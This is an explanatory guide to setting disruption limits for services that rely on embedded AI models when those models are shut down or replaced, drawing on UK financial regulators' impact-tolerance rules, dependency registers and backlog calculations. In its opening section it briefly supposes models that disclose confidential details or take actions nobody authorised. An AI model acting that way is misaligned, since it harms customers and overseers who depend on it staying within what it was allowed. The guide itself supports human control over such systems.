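# Setting tolerable disruption limits for shutting down or replacing embedded AI systems

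## What a disruption limit is and how an AI model comes to be withdrawn

A disruption limit is the longest time an organisation will let one of its services fail before the harm becomes too great to accept. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom call it an impact tolerance, and since 2022 they have required banks, insurers and similar firms to set one for each of their most important services. The same idea now applies wherever an organisation has built an AI model into its work. A model that sorts insurance claims or screens payments for fraud may begin to give wrong answers, disclose confidential details or take actions that nobody authorised. Whoever decides whether to switch it off needs to know how long the service can do without it.

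This kind of dependence is already common in finance. About three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, according to a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024 (cited in Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. The developer is the company that makes and supplies such a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own services. Withdrawal means taking a deployed model out of use, whether the deployer, the developer or a government makes the decision. The fallback is whatever then keeps the service going, whether that is another model, a set of fixed rules or people.

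### The limit in the regulators' terms

Two UK authorities set the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and markets. Both define an impact tolerance as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to what they call an important business service, and require that one of its measures be a length of time.

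The FCA and the PRA differ over which harm marks the limit. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), a review of firms' progress in applying the rules, defines the limit as the point at which any further disruption could cause intolerable harm to one or more of the firm's clients, or endanger the financial system or the orderly working of markets. The PRA's *Operational resilience*, its standing guidance to firms, puts the limit where further disruption would threaten the firm's safety and soundness, the protection of policyholders (for insurers) or, for firms that meet certain criteria, the country's financial stability. A bank that answers to both regulators may therefore have two limits for one service, though it can set them at the same point.

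An important business service is one that a firm, or someone acting for it, provides to people outside the firm, and whose disruption could cause the kinds of harm just described. Payroll does not count because it serves the firm's own staff. A whole line of business, such as mortgages, does not count either, because the PRA treats it as a collection of services. The service has to deliver a particular outcome to users the firm can identify, and the PRA expects each firm's list to be fairly short.

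The term impact tolerance comes from *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (July 2018), a discussion paper issued jointly by the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. Firms at the time might choose which computer systems to upgrade by age, cost or how often they broke down. The regulators thought this could overlook what customers need, which is for the service to continue, whichever system provides it. They wanted boards to assume that systems would fail and to put more effort into back-up plans. A consultation followed in December 2019, and the final rules in March 2021. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to become able to stay within the limits they had set. The rules bind only financial firms. A hospital or a local council can use the same method, but no regulator will check its figures under these rules.

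The simplest tolerance is a period or a deadline, such as 24 hours or the end of the day. The Bank of England's tolerance for CHAPS, a UK payment system it runs, is that every payment should settle by the end of the operating day, even in extreme circumstances. A firm can also combine time with volume by undertaking that a service will not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for longer than a stated period. Some firms objected during the consultation that a compulsory time measure would encourage box-ticking. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021) records that the regulators kept the measure because they thought firms would otherwise not plan properly for continuity. Combining time with volume is often more useful for AI, because in many cases a service that loses its model will continue at lower volume, speed or quality.

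### Two older measures

Business continuity planning, which prepares organisations for fires, floods and computer failures, already had two time limits that are easy to confuse with an impact tolerance. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary takes both definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The maximum tolerable period of disruption is how long a product, service or activity can be unavailable before the adverse effects become unacceptable. The recovery time objective is a shorter period within which the organisation aims to resume the disrupted activity at some minimum capacity.

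The maximum tolerable period of disruption is closer to an impact tolerance, and in many organisations the two figures may well coincide. They differ in whose harm counts. TechTarget's *Maximum tolerable period of disruption (MTPOD) vs. RTO and RPO* quotes an older British standard, BS 25999, which set the period at the point where the organisation's viability would be "irrevocably threatened". The ISO wording is looser and does not specify to whom the effects must be unacceptable. Under the FCA's definition of an impact tolerance, intolerable harm to a single client can be enough. A large insurer could probably survive a month of unpaid claims, but a family waiting for money to repair its roof might not manage a week. An insurer that planned only for its own survival would therefore set the limit far too late. The maximum tolerable period can also apply to any activity, including internal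 ones, whereas an impact tolerance applies only to a service with outside users.

In 2018 the Bank of England described a recovery time objective as a desired outcome that a firm achieves with high probability, and an impact tolerance as an upper limit that a firm should breach only in the most extreme scenarios. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, guidance from before the 2025 deadline, adds the practical difference that someone still has to clear the backlog after a service is restored. Firms therefore commonly set the recovery time objective well inside the tolerance.

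A disruption can last much longer than the absence of the AI model that caused it. Suppose that an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, all normally handled by a model, and that its staff can manage only 300 without it. The backlog then grows by 700 claims a day. Suppose also that the replacement model can process 1,400 claims a day, which leaves capacity for 400 old claims after the new ones are handled. If the insurer has no model for *t* days, the backlog reaches 700*t* and takes 700*t*/400, or 1.75*t*, days to clear, so the whole disruption lasts 2.75*t* days. An insurer with a tolerance of 11 days would need the replacement working by the end of day 4. An organisation therefore cannot simply copy its impact tolerance into the contract for a spare model, because it also needs time to clear the backlog.

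### How a model goes out of use

The most familiar case is a short outage, in which a fault at the developer or the cloud company hosting the model cuts off access. Nobody chooses an outage, but it has the same effects as a withdrawal while it lasts. The FCA cites the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as the sort of event that firms should include in their tests.

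A rollback replaces a faulty model with an earlier version. This is the mildest remedy because the service still has a model, but the earlier version must still be available, and the staff and software around it may have adjusted to the newer one. The deployer also does not always control which version it gets. Shelby includes a supplier changing its model or becoming unavailable among the events for which a firm needs a rehearsed alternative.

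A government can also order a suspension. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026).

Planned retirement is the most orderly kind of withdrawal. The developer announces a date after which it will stop running an old model, and deployers have until then to move off it. The loss is permanent, but the notice lets deployers plan the move as an ordinary project.

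Lastly, a deployer may itself decide to stop using the model, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude from its systems in 2026. Reasons include misbehaviour, cost, a change in the law and a quarrel with the developer.

### Why misbehaviour is harder to plan for than an outage

Unlike an outage, the withdrawal of a misbehaving model is a disruption that someone has to start on purpose, often while the model is still answering every request and the service looks healthy from outside. The deployer may therefore be able to pick a quiet hour, call in extra staff first, or move the work over in stages. But the deployer also has to weigh a certain and immediate disruption against a harm that may so far be only suspected, and a manager could easily put that decision off.

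One passage in the PRA's guidance fits this situation, although it was not written with AI models in mind. The PRA notes that continuing a service through a disruption can do more damage than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure of the integrity of the underlying data. A firm may also decide not to resume a service within the time it has set, because the PRA does not want firms to act inappropriately just to meet a tolerance. For a deployer, this means that an approaching limit is a reason to have an alternative ready, but not by itself a reason to switch a faulty model back on.

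It is also hard to predict when a model withdrawn for misbehaviour will return to service. Waiting is often a sensible response to an outage, because engineers generally know what working order looks like and are trying to restore it. After misbehaviour, somebody must find the cause, the developer may have to retrain the model, and the deployer must confirm that the repair has worked. No one can promise how long any of that will take. A recovery time objective for the model itself therefore means very little, and the deployer can sensibly set one only for the service, assuming that a fallback will keep it running.

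The model may also never come back, because the developer can't repair it or the deployer no longer trusts it. A team can handle a weekend outage by working overtime and postponing checks, but it can't sustain a service that way for six months. A fallback for withdrawal therefore has to be able to serve as the normal way of working until a replacement arrives.

When a model is withdrawn, the easiest substitutes are its previous version and the most closely related model in its family, but these are also the most likely to share its fault. Developers tend to build successive versions of a model, and smaller models in the same family, with much the same data and training methods. A tendency that comes from the training data could therefore affect the whole family, although a bug in one update may be absent from the version before it.

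A single decision can also disrupt several services at once if they all use the same model. The PRA expects firms to consider, when they set each tolerance, what happens if related services that share a resource fail together.

The PRA tells firms to disregard the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. That is right for the limit itself, because a customer who cannot make a payment is no better off if the bank stopped the model deliberately. An organisation that already has a sound tolerance for its payments service therefore does not need a second one for AI. It probably does need a different plan for staying within that tolerance, because a plan that relies on the model's return will fail if the model is withdrawn.

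### The limit belongs to the service

The regulators proposed in 2018 that an impact tolerance should apply to the service and not to the systems behind it, and their final 2021 rules define it that way. Technology is one of the resources a service uses, along with people, processes, facilities and information, and Shelby places AI models in the same category. Requirements for each resource, including recovery time objectives, follow from the service's tolerance.

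In an example from the PRA's guidance, a firm may need its risk management department to clear a trade before executing it. Trade execution is the important business service, and clearance is a step within it that must also be resilient. If an AI model now clears the trades, losing the model stops trading unless a person or another system can clear them instead. The firm still has only one limit to meet, which is the limit for trade execution.

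A model can stay off for months without a breach if the fallback keeps the service at a tolerable level. A breach can also happen while the model is running. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps answering every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse, because the applicants no longer resemble the ones it was built for. This harms customers, but a measure that counts only hours of downtime would not detect it.

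A model therefore has no disruption limit of its own. A bank might use one model both to screen payments for fraud and to draft replies to complaints. It might manage without the fraud screening for a few hours and without the drafting for some weeks, but if it withdraws the model, both periods start at the same time.

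## Finding which services depend on the model

The disruption limit is set for a service, so an organisation also starts with services when it looks for dependence on AI models. It takes a service, such as paying claims or opening accounts, and traces what each step needs. This can uncover models that nobody thought to list, which the organisation would miss if it started from a list of its known models. It records the results in a dependency register, a table that lists every AI component under the service it supports.

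### Building the register

UK financial firms already have to do much of this work. According to a 2024 briefing on the legal website JD Supra, the FCA wants them to identify and document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important business service, along with their relationships with outside suppliers. Shelby proposes that firms extend this map to AI by marking each AI component a service relies on, whether they built it, bought it inside another product or use it as an external service.

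A bank that opens accounts for small businesses needs staff to review applications, a procedure for checking identity, a website, an office where people can handle confidential papers, and current sanctions lists. Someone who followed one application from start to finish might find several AI components. The bank's engineers may have built a tool that uses a large developer's model to read company accounts. A purchased identity-checking product may match passport photographs to selfies, using a model whose developer the bank has never dealt with. One team may have started, without asking anyone, to type directors' names into a chatbot to look for bad press.

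Probably only the engineers' tool is on a central list. Shelby explains that AI often enters a firm below the level at which the firm catalogues its services, either inside a supplier's product or when a team adds a model to its own workflow. Model-risk and data science staff check AI systems for accuracy and fairness, while resilience staff keep services running, and Shelby writes that the two groups rarely share a register. A model can therefore pass every fairness check without anyone recording which services would stop without it. Shelby gives no figures for how often this happens.

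No single source will show every service that depends on the model, so it helps to compare several, such as purchasing records, expense claims, logs of network traffic to AI developers, and interviews with the people who do the work. For a purchased product, the bank has to ask the supplier which model it uses, who developed the model, where it runs, and whether the product still works with the model turned off. If it doesn't, withdrawing the model means losing the whole product.

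Each row of the register should describe one use of a model in one service, so a model that both screens payments and drafts replies to complaints takes two rows. A useful row lists the model's developer, the product's supplier if that is a different company, and the person who keeps the row up to date. It also lists the fallback, how long the fallback takes to start, and the share of normal volume it can carry.

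### What firms' maps leave out

In March 2026 the FCA published a review of firms' annual self-assessments, which covered the quality of their maps. Its findings concern mapping in general rather than AI. *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, lists the good practice: firms drew on several data sources, made named people responsible for the mapping data, assessed their dependence on outside suppliers, and checked whether too many key staff worked in one place. The main weakness was that some firms mapped their technology and neglected everything else. Covington, another law firm, adds that incomplete maps, especially of outside suppliers, can stop firms from finding and fixing their weak points.

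Both weaknesses matter more when the technology is an AI model. A map that covers only technology may well include the model, but it will omit the people and procedures that could take over from it, so it can't show whether the service would survive if the model were withdrawn. A map with gaps in its supplier information will miss the models inside purchased products.

Those products are a large part of what there is to find. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA, drew responses from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that some 86% of them were using AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned that the surveys differed in scope and in who answered, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in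 financial services* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that the survey was also voluntary. Firms with little AI may have been less likely to reply.

Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. After speaking to around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own approach to risk, as MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports.

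The task is still manageable for most firms. Wraight notes that almost half of the respondents reported ten or fewer AI systems, and that the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total. Firms rated only about 7% of all systems as highly material. But these figures leave out AI that firms had not discovered, so a first search will probably find more than a firm would have reported.

### Sorting the dependencies

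A long register is of little use until someone decides which rows deserve attention. In July 2026 Shelby, of the University of Oxford's computer science department, proposed the Criticality-Substitutability Matrix for this purpose. It classifies each dependency by its criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much the AI component contributes to an important business service, and how much of the service's impact tolerance its failure would use up. Substitutability is how easily the firm could continue the service if it lost the component or the component got worse.

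Criticality is either high or low. Substitutability has three classes:

- A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or developer with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is degradable if the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, on a reduced path or one without AI, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules.
- It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists, so that losing the model stops the service.

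Shelby combines the two axes into four tiers, each with its own treatment.

| Criticality | Class | Tier | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Irreducible | 1 | Obtain assurance about the developer's resilience, plan for exit and continuity, keep the board informed, and work to create an alternative |
| High | Degradable or substitutable | 2 | Decide how long the service can run with the model impaired or removed, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
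| Low | Irreducible | 3 | Contain and monitor, and watch for the model spreading into critical services |
| Low | Substitutable | 4 | Ordinary monitoring and change control |
| Low | Degradable | None given | None given |

Two levels of criticality and three classes make six combinations, but Shelby's published table of treatments covers only five, omitting dependencies that are low in criticality and degradable. This is probably an oversight, but it matters because many everyday uses of AI belong in that group. For example, if a model that summarises meetings disappears, people will take their own notes. Tier 4 seems the natural place for these dependencies, since little depends on the model and a fallback exists. The register should still note what the fallback is, because a manual method is more likely than a competing product to disappear through neglect.

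The axes also overlap. A model's failure uses up less of the tolerance when a good fallback exists, so a firm could count the same fallback twice, first to rate the model as less critical and then to rate it as degradable. The simplest remedy is to judge criticality as though there were no fallback.

The second difficulty is that a degradable dependency must have a fallback that works within the impact tolerance, but a substitutable one needs only a replacement within "acceptable" time. A firm might reasonably accept three months to change developers. If the service can tolerate only two days of disruption and has no manual path, it will stop long before the new model arrives, yet the firm can still put the dependency in Tier 2 under the matrix. It is safer to apply the tolerance to both classes, so that a dependency counts as substitutable only if the replacement can be working in time.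 A firm that has not yet set its tolerances can record how long each alternative takes and assign the tiers later.

The matrix is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. It is unclear whether two assessors would put the same dependency in the same tier, or whether the tiers predict which services suffer most when a model is withdrawn. Shelby describes the matrix as qualitative and suggests that a numerical score, based on the effort and time a substitution takes, could replace its judgements. For now, it is a sensible way to decide what to look at first, but a Tier 2 rating is not evidence that a service would survive losing the model.

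### A customer-service assistant

Shelby applies the matrix to three invented but typical cases. In the first, a firm uses a large language model to answer customers' initial queries. The model's criticality is high because customers see it constantly and it does much of the work. The firm has kept a contact centre with enough staff to handle the full volume, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. The firm should decide how long the service can run without the model, keep the contact centre's capacity and skills, and rehearse switching back to people.

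Shelby warns that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre once the assistant works well. Suppose customers send 5,000 queries a day and each adviser can handle 50. If the firm considers the service tolerable as long as it can answer 60% of queries, the fallback needs 60 advisers. A firm that starts with 100 and does not replace those who leave may have 55 two years later. They can answer 2,750 queries a day, 250 too few. The dependency has then become irreducible and moved to Tier 1, although the model has not changed and the register still lists it in Tier 2.

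No single departure would have looked like a decision about resilience, and the managers who approved the savings may never have seen the register. According to HFW, the FCA considers it good practice for firms to reassess their services and tolerances every year or after material changes to the business. A yearly review could catch this kind of decline, but only if the reviewer compares current staffing with what the fallback requires. Writing the minimum into the row, here 60 advisers, makes that comparison easy. The firm could also require approval from the person responsible for the service before anyone cuts staffing below that number.

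Dependencies can also change tier because the model takes on more work. Shelby warns that a low-criticality use in Tier 3 may spread into a critical service without anyone reclassifying it. AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over several steps, make this more likely. DIGIT reports that of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents and 46% had agents that could act within set rules. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), some industry participants thought that changing developers might become harder as agents spread through firms' core processes. A dependency that was substitutable when first recorded may therefore not be so a year later.

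### A transaction-monitoring model

In Shelby's second case, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model. The model is part of an important payments service, so its criticality is high. If the firm has dismantled the old rules engine and has no other way to monitor payments without AI, the dependency is irreducible and falls in Tier 1.

Shelby advises the firm to seek assurance about the model and its developer, watch for a gradual decline in accuracy, and plan for continuity or exit, possibly by maintaining a set of fallback rules. The firm can either accept the exposure openly or pay to ensure that losing the model would degrade the service rather than stop it. An ordinary review of the model would not reveal this choice, because the model might be more accurate than the rules it replaced. The exposure came from removing the old rules engine,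 which may have looked like routine tidying.

The rating depends on how quickly the firm could get another model. Competing monitoring products may well exist. If the firm could install one within its tolerance, the dependency is substitutable and belongs in Tier 2, but if installation takes months, it belongs in Tier 1. The old rules are worth keeping only if someone continues to update them, because criminals change their methods and rules left unrevised for three years could miss much of what the model now catches.

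### Adding up exposure by developer

In the third case, one external developer's model runs the customer-service assistant, several internal productivity tools, and the analysis of documents from new customers. Shelby suggests that no single use may be critical, which is hard to reconcile with the assistant's high rating in the first case. Either way, if the firm loses the developer, it loses all these functions at once, and a register that rates each row separately does not show the combined effect.

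Two rows can also rely on the same fallback. Suppose the firm now has 70 contact-centre advisers and would need 60 of them without the assistant. Suppose also that reading new customers' documents by hand takes 20 people, whom the firm plans to borrow from the contact centre. Each plan works by itself, but if both uses of the model stop together, the firm needs 80 people and has 70. At least one of the two services will then fall below the level its plan assumed, so the two rows cannot both count as degradable.

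To find such conflicts, the firm can sort the register by developer and, for each developer, assume that all its models are unavailable. It then lists the affected services, adds up the staff and equipment their fallbacks need, and reclassifies any row whose fallback is no longer available. This count should include models inside purchased products, and a fallback that runs on the same developer's models does not qualify. A dispute with a developer may leave a firm without any of that developer's models, as the Pentagon's removal of Claude illustrates.

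Shelby would treat such a developer as a candidate critical third party, a supplier that the UK Treasury designates because its failure could threaten the financial system. Only the Treasury can designate one, and a single firm cannot see how many others rely on the same company. However, it can still assess the developer as one large exposure, even if every row beneath it looks minor.

The same exercise is worth repeating for the cloud companies that host the models, because two developers may use the same one. According to *BoE/FCA*, a notice from the law firm CMS, the three largest companies in the 2024 survey accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported but only 44% of the model providers. DIGIT reports that the 2026 figure for cloud and computing was 79%. A firm that spreads its work across several developers may therefore still depend on one cloud company for most of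 it.

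## Setting how long a service can run without the model

Once an organisation knows which services depend on a model, it has to decide how much disruption each service's users could bear. The PRA describes a method in SS1/21, its supervisory statement on impact tolerances. The wording in force in August 2026 is the same as in March 2022, and the method does not depend on whether the service uses AI.

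### Lengthening the disruption

The firm assumes that the service has stopped completely, picks a period, say one day, and judges how much harm a stoppage of that length would do. If the harm would be tolerable, the firm tries two days, then three, and so on until the harm becomes intolerable. It then sets the limit just short of that point. In the PRA's illustration, a firm judges that losing a service for five days would put the country's financial stability at risk, so it sets its tolerance within five days. The PRA rulebook's binding rules for insurers require the limit to specify the "first point" at which a disruption poses such a risk. A firm whose customers suffer gradually therefore can't choose a later point on the grounds that the damage would be more obvious by then.

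An insurer that pays home claims might judge that a one-day delay would lead to some angry phone calls. After two days, some families with flooded houses would be paying for hotels themselves, and by the third day a few would have run out of money. The PRA suggests that firms support such judgements with numerical and non-numerical indicators. Indicators of harm to the firm include profit and loss, reputation and the chance of legal or regulatory censure. For harm to policyholders, an insurer considers the type of product and customer, how much the insured risk matters to the customer, and whether similar cover is available elsewhere.

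The hardest part is deciding when harm becomes intolerable. In a commentary on the FCA's 2026 review, Tarandeep Tatla of the consultancy Protiviti writes that firms can usually describe the harm a disruption would cause but often struggle with the idea of intolerable harm. A practical test is whether the firm could put things right afterwards. A firm can make up for a refund that arrives three days late by paying interest, but it probably can't make up for a house purchase that collapsed because the buyer's money did not arrive, or for a week that a disabled customer spent without heating.

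### What to leave out, and why busy periods count

The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will occur and to disregard its cause, probability and frequency. The cause makes no difference to users. If probability counted, a board could justify a longer limit by arguing that its developer's models rarely misbehave, but few organisations have used these models for long enough to know whether that is true.

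The limit does not account for how often disruptions happen, because it describes what users can bear from a single disruption. This keeps the calculation simple, but a deployer might withdraw an AI model, restore it and withdraw it again within a month. Each disruption can stay within the limit while together they add up to more than customers would accept. A firm that expects repeated withdrawals needs to track the total disruption separately.

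The PRA wants a tolerance to apply at peak times as well as in normal circumstances, and suggests that firms consider different times of day and different points in the year. A payments service might cope with an afternoon's outage in the middle of the month but fail badly if the same outage fell on the day most employers pay wages. A model's misbehaviour may also be more likely to come to light at busy times, because a model that handles more cases has more chances to make an error that someone notices.

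### Whose harm sets the limit

The limit can depend on whose harm is being considered. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities on behalf of small and medium-sized asset managers. After six hours of disruption, the customers have trouble settling their trades, which puts them at risk of harm. After eight hours, the damage to the firm's reputation threatens its own safety and soundness. The firm therefore sets one limit for customers and another for itself, and invests enough to meet the six-hour limit, which means it also meets the eight-hour one.

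The gap is only two hours here, but for a large insurer that handles household claims it could be weeks. A delay in those claims might never affect the financial system, since other insurers would keep paying their own customers. At a large bank, a disruption to the payments service could harm the financial system before it harms most individual customers. Those customers can wait until the next day for a transfer, but other banks may be counting on that day's receipts to make their own payments.

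A firm therefore has to work out each point separately before it can tell which comes first. Under the PRA's guidance, a firm that answers to both regulators may concentrate on the stricter limit, provided it can show that it considered the PRA's objectives when setting the limits, that its recovery arrangements also meet the PRA's limit, and that it considered that limit when testing.

A limit based on the average customer may be too long for the most exposed customers. The FCA's definition refers to intolerable harm to any one or more clients, and the most exposed few may reach that point long before the rest. A firm can set a shorter limit for them or make sure the fallback serves them first. It should choose before the model goes down, because the two options require different staffing and software.

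### When to add volume or value

If a service continues at a reduced rate without its model, it is unclear when the time limit should start. Someone has to decide whether a claims department working at 45% of its usual volume is disrupted or within its normal variation.

The PRA requires firms to consider adding a measure besides time, such as the volume or value of the transactions a disruption interrupts. Volume suits services that handle many similar cases, such as claims or account applications. Value is better where cases vary widely in size, as with payments between businesses, because one large failed transfer may matter more than a thousand small ones. Before the 2025 deadline, the FCA found that firms had mostly set limits using time alone, and it suggested other measures, including the type of customer, how critical the transaction was and estimated losses.

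In a statement of 12 June 2026 for payment system operators and their service providers, the Bank of England said that measuring disruption by time alone may not be enough. It expects at least one other measure, such as the financial loss to users, and leaves the choice to the operators.

When a firm sets a limit using two measures, it is safer to state that whichever is reached first applies. One of the PRA's examples combines a volume of interrupted transactions with a number of hours of disruption. If a bank wrote this as "more than 10,000 payments and more than 24 hours", a failure that stopped a million payments for 23 hours would not count as a breach.

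### Working out the limit from a backlog

Suppose an insurer uses a model to triage claims, which means reading each one, judging how urgent it is and sending it to the right team. In the busy season, the model triages all 4,000 claims that arrive each day. The insurer has 60 trained staff who can each triage 30 claims a day, or 1,800 in total. It judges that harm becomes intolerable when 11,000 claims are waiting.

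Let *D* be the number of claims that arrive each day, *C* the number the fallback can handle, and *B* the largest tolerable backlog. Without the model, the backlog grows by *D* − *C* each day. As long as *C* is below *D*, the time until the backlog reaches its limit is:

*B* / (*D* − *C*) days

For this insurer, the limit is 11,000 / (4,000 − 1,800) = 5 days. With no staff to take over, *C* is zero and the limit falls to 2.75 days. If *C* is at least *D*, no backlog builds up, and the limit depends on something else, such as how long the staff can keep up the pace.

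The insurer can state that no more than 11,000 claims may wait at any time, and that triage must therefore not stop completely for more than 2.75 days or run at 45% of its busy-season volume for more than 5 days. Training more staff would let it last longer without the model, but the limit on waiting claims would stay the same because customers can't bear a longer queue.

The insurer can calculate *B*, here 11,000, by deciding how many days a household could safely wait for triage and multiplying by the number of claims that arrive each day. This works if staff always take the oldest claim first, because the claims still waiting are then the most recent arrivals. At 4,000 claims a day, a backlog of 11,000 consists of the last 2.75 days' claims, so no customer has waited longer than that.

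The limit also depends on the season. In a quiet summer week with 3,000 claims a day, a wait of 2.75 days means a backlog of 8,250 claims, and the staff would take almost seven days to fall that far behind. A limit calculated from July volumes would be nearly two days too long for January.

Handling urgent claims first spares them the backlog but makes the other claims wait longer. If 400 of the daily claims are urgent and staff always handle those immediately, the backlog still reaches 11,000 on day 5, but it consists entirely of non-urgent claims, which arrive at 3,600 a day, and their longest wait rises to just over three days. That may be worthwhile, but triage is meant to identify the urgent claims, so staff need another way to recognise them, such as a question on the claim form.

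### Clearing the backlog

When a replacement model starts, 11,000 claims are still waiting and new ones continue to arrive. If the restored service can handle *M* claims a day, and *M* is higher than *D*, the backlog clears in:

*B* / (*M* − *D*) days

Processing 4,800 claims a day leaves the insurer 800 a day to spare, so clearing the backlog takes 13.75 days. Customers therefore feel the effects of a five-day withdrawal for almost 19 days. If a storm pushed demand up to 6,000 claims a day, the backlog would keep growing even after the service was restored.

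The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on spare capacity. If the 60 staff keep triaging after the replacement starts, the insurer can handle 6,600 claims a day and clear the backlog in a little over four days. Sending them back to their usual jobs on the day it starts would be a mistake, because the backlog would take much longer to clear.

Reconciling work done by hand with the computer records can also slow recovery. The *2025 Market Wide Scenario Exercise Report* from Lloyd's (2026), the London insurance market, describes an exercise in which managing agents, the companies that manage its underwriting, worked through an invented cyber-attack that cut off a large broker for about two weeks. To clear the backlog, many planned to put urgent claims and vulnerable customers first, move in staff trained for more than one job, and bring work back in phases. They also planned to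 log everything handled manually to avoid paying the same claim twice. If such checks took up 400 claims' worth of the triage insurer's capacity each day, its spare capacity would halve and clearing the backlog would take nearly four weeks.

A firm must also decide when the disruption ends. The triage insurer measures harm by the number of claims waiting, which is highest on day 5 and falls afterwards, so it can let the clearing period run beyond the limit. Another firm may promise to be back to normal within *T* days. If its staff stop helping once the replacement starts, the replacement must be running within *T*(*M* − *D*)/(*M* − *C*) days. With the insurer's figures and a ten-day promise, the firm would have less than three days to get a new model working.

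A second withdrawal soon after the first leaves the insurer much less time. Seven days after the replacement starts, the insurer has cleared 5,600 claims and 5,400 are still waiting. If it then has to switch off the replacement, the backlog reaches 11,000 again in about two and a half days, even though the tolerance has not changed. The insurer should therefore recalculate its remaining time from the current backlog whenever it considers a withdrawal.

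### What the fallback has to achieve

A fallback must start within the limit and last until a replacement is ready. It can meet one condition and fail the other. Staff who can take over within an hour may be overwhelmed by the end of the week, while an outside contractor with hundreds of trained people may need ten days to begin.

The five-day figure assumes that all 60 staff start at once. If they start *s* days late, claims pile up at the full rate until then, and the limit becomes (*B* − *Cs*)/(*D* − *C*) days. A one-day delay reduces the insurer's limit from 5 days to about 4.2, and a two-day delay reduces it to about 3.4. Such delays might happen because nobody can find the old instructions or the staff no longer have access to the system. Without any staff, the backlog reaches 11,000 after 2.75 days. This is the deadline for starting the fallback, but a sensible plan aims to start much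 earlier.

The second condition depends on how long a replacement takes. If it takes *R* days, the fallback must handle at least *D* − *B*/*R* claims a day. A ten-day wait requires 2,900 claims a day, 1,100 more than the staff can manage, and a thirty-day wait requires about 3,630, close to the full daily demand. In a long withdrawal, the tolerance for delay runs out and the fallback has to do nearly all of the model's work, which would take far more than 60 people.

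The fallback can combine several methods. The FCA distinguishes recovery plans, which restore a service, from response plans, which are other actions that allow more time for the recovery. The insurer might write fixed rules to sort its simplest claims, such as those for cracked windscreens. If the rules dealt with 1,100 claims a day, they and the staff together could keep the service running for ten days.

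Only correct work should count towards *C*. The PRA does not consider a service within its tolerance if it continues without sufficient integrity. If out-of-practice staff send one claim in ten to the wrong team, and someone must triage it again, their real capacity is 1,620 and the limit falls to just over four and a half days.

### Common errors

The limit should reflect how long customers can wait, not how quickly the insurer currently recovers. Suppose the insurer's engineers fixed the last three outages within four hours, but customers could have waited 2.75 days. If the insurer set a four-hour limit, it would spend money to meet a target that protects nobody. Copying the recovery time would be worse if installing a new model took nine days, because a nine-day limit would accept four days of intolerable harm. For payment systems, the Bank of England likewise treats the impact tolerance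 as separate from the two-hour maximum recovery time that international principles set for some services.

Another error is to set the same limit for every service. A 24-hour limit might be far too long for screening payments and needlessly strict for answering complaints. The PRA also expects firms to consider how short each tolerance is when they decide which weaknesses to fix first, and identical limits don't help them choose.

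Firms might also consider each service as though the others were running normally. The PRA says services may be related because they share resources or because their failure would hurt similar users at the same time. Shared resources affect *C*. If the insurer's plan for another service needs 20 of the 60 triage staff, and one withdrawal stops both services, triage has 40 people left and the limit drops from 5 days to just under 4. Shared users affect *B*. A family that can't get its claim triaged may cope if someone answers the telephone, but it will reach intolerable harm sooner if the helpline ran on the same model and has stopped too. The PRA asks for a proportionate effort, so a firm need not calculate every combination. The obvious place to start is with services that use the same developer's models.

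The most serious error is to choose a limit because it is easy to meet. Firms mostly set their own limits, so an insurer could double its time limit without hiring anyone by raising its tolerable backlog from 11,000 to 22,000. Firms may also be tempted to leave some services without a limit. Before the 2025 deadline, the FCA found that a few firms had left some off their lists of important services because they believed competitors could serve the customers during an outage. It said that one factor alone was not enough to exclude a service, and that firms should identify important services without considering their ability to respond or recover.

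A firm can guard against this by writing down the point of intolerable harm, and the reasons for it, before anyone looks at the recovery plan. People who know the customers, such as complaints staff, are better placed to do this than the team that runs the model. If the firm then finds it can't meet the limit, the PRA expects it to produce an improvement plan with a suitable timetable. An insurer that needs three weeks to replace its model should therefore keep the five-day limit and record the shortfall. Lengthening the limit to three weeks would hide the reason for spending money on a better fallback.

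### How firms justify their limits

The FCA reviewed firms' reasoning before and after the March 2025 deadline. In the first review, it found a wide range of limits with little explanation of when harm became intolerable, and it often had to ask firms for more information. It told firms to put their full reasoning in their self-assessments so that boards would understand what they were approving. The PRA also expects firms to record why they set each tolerance.

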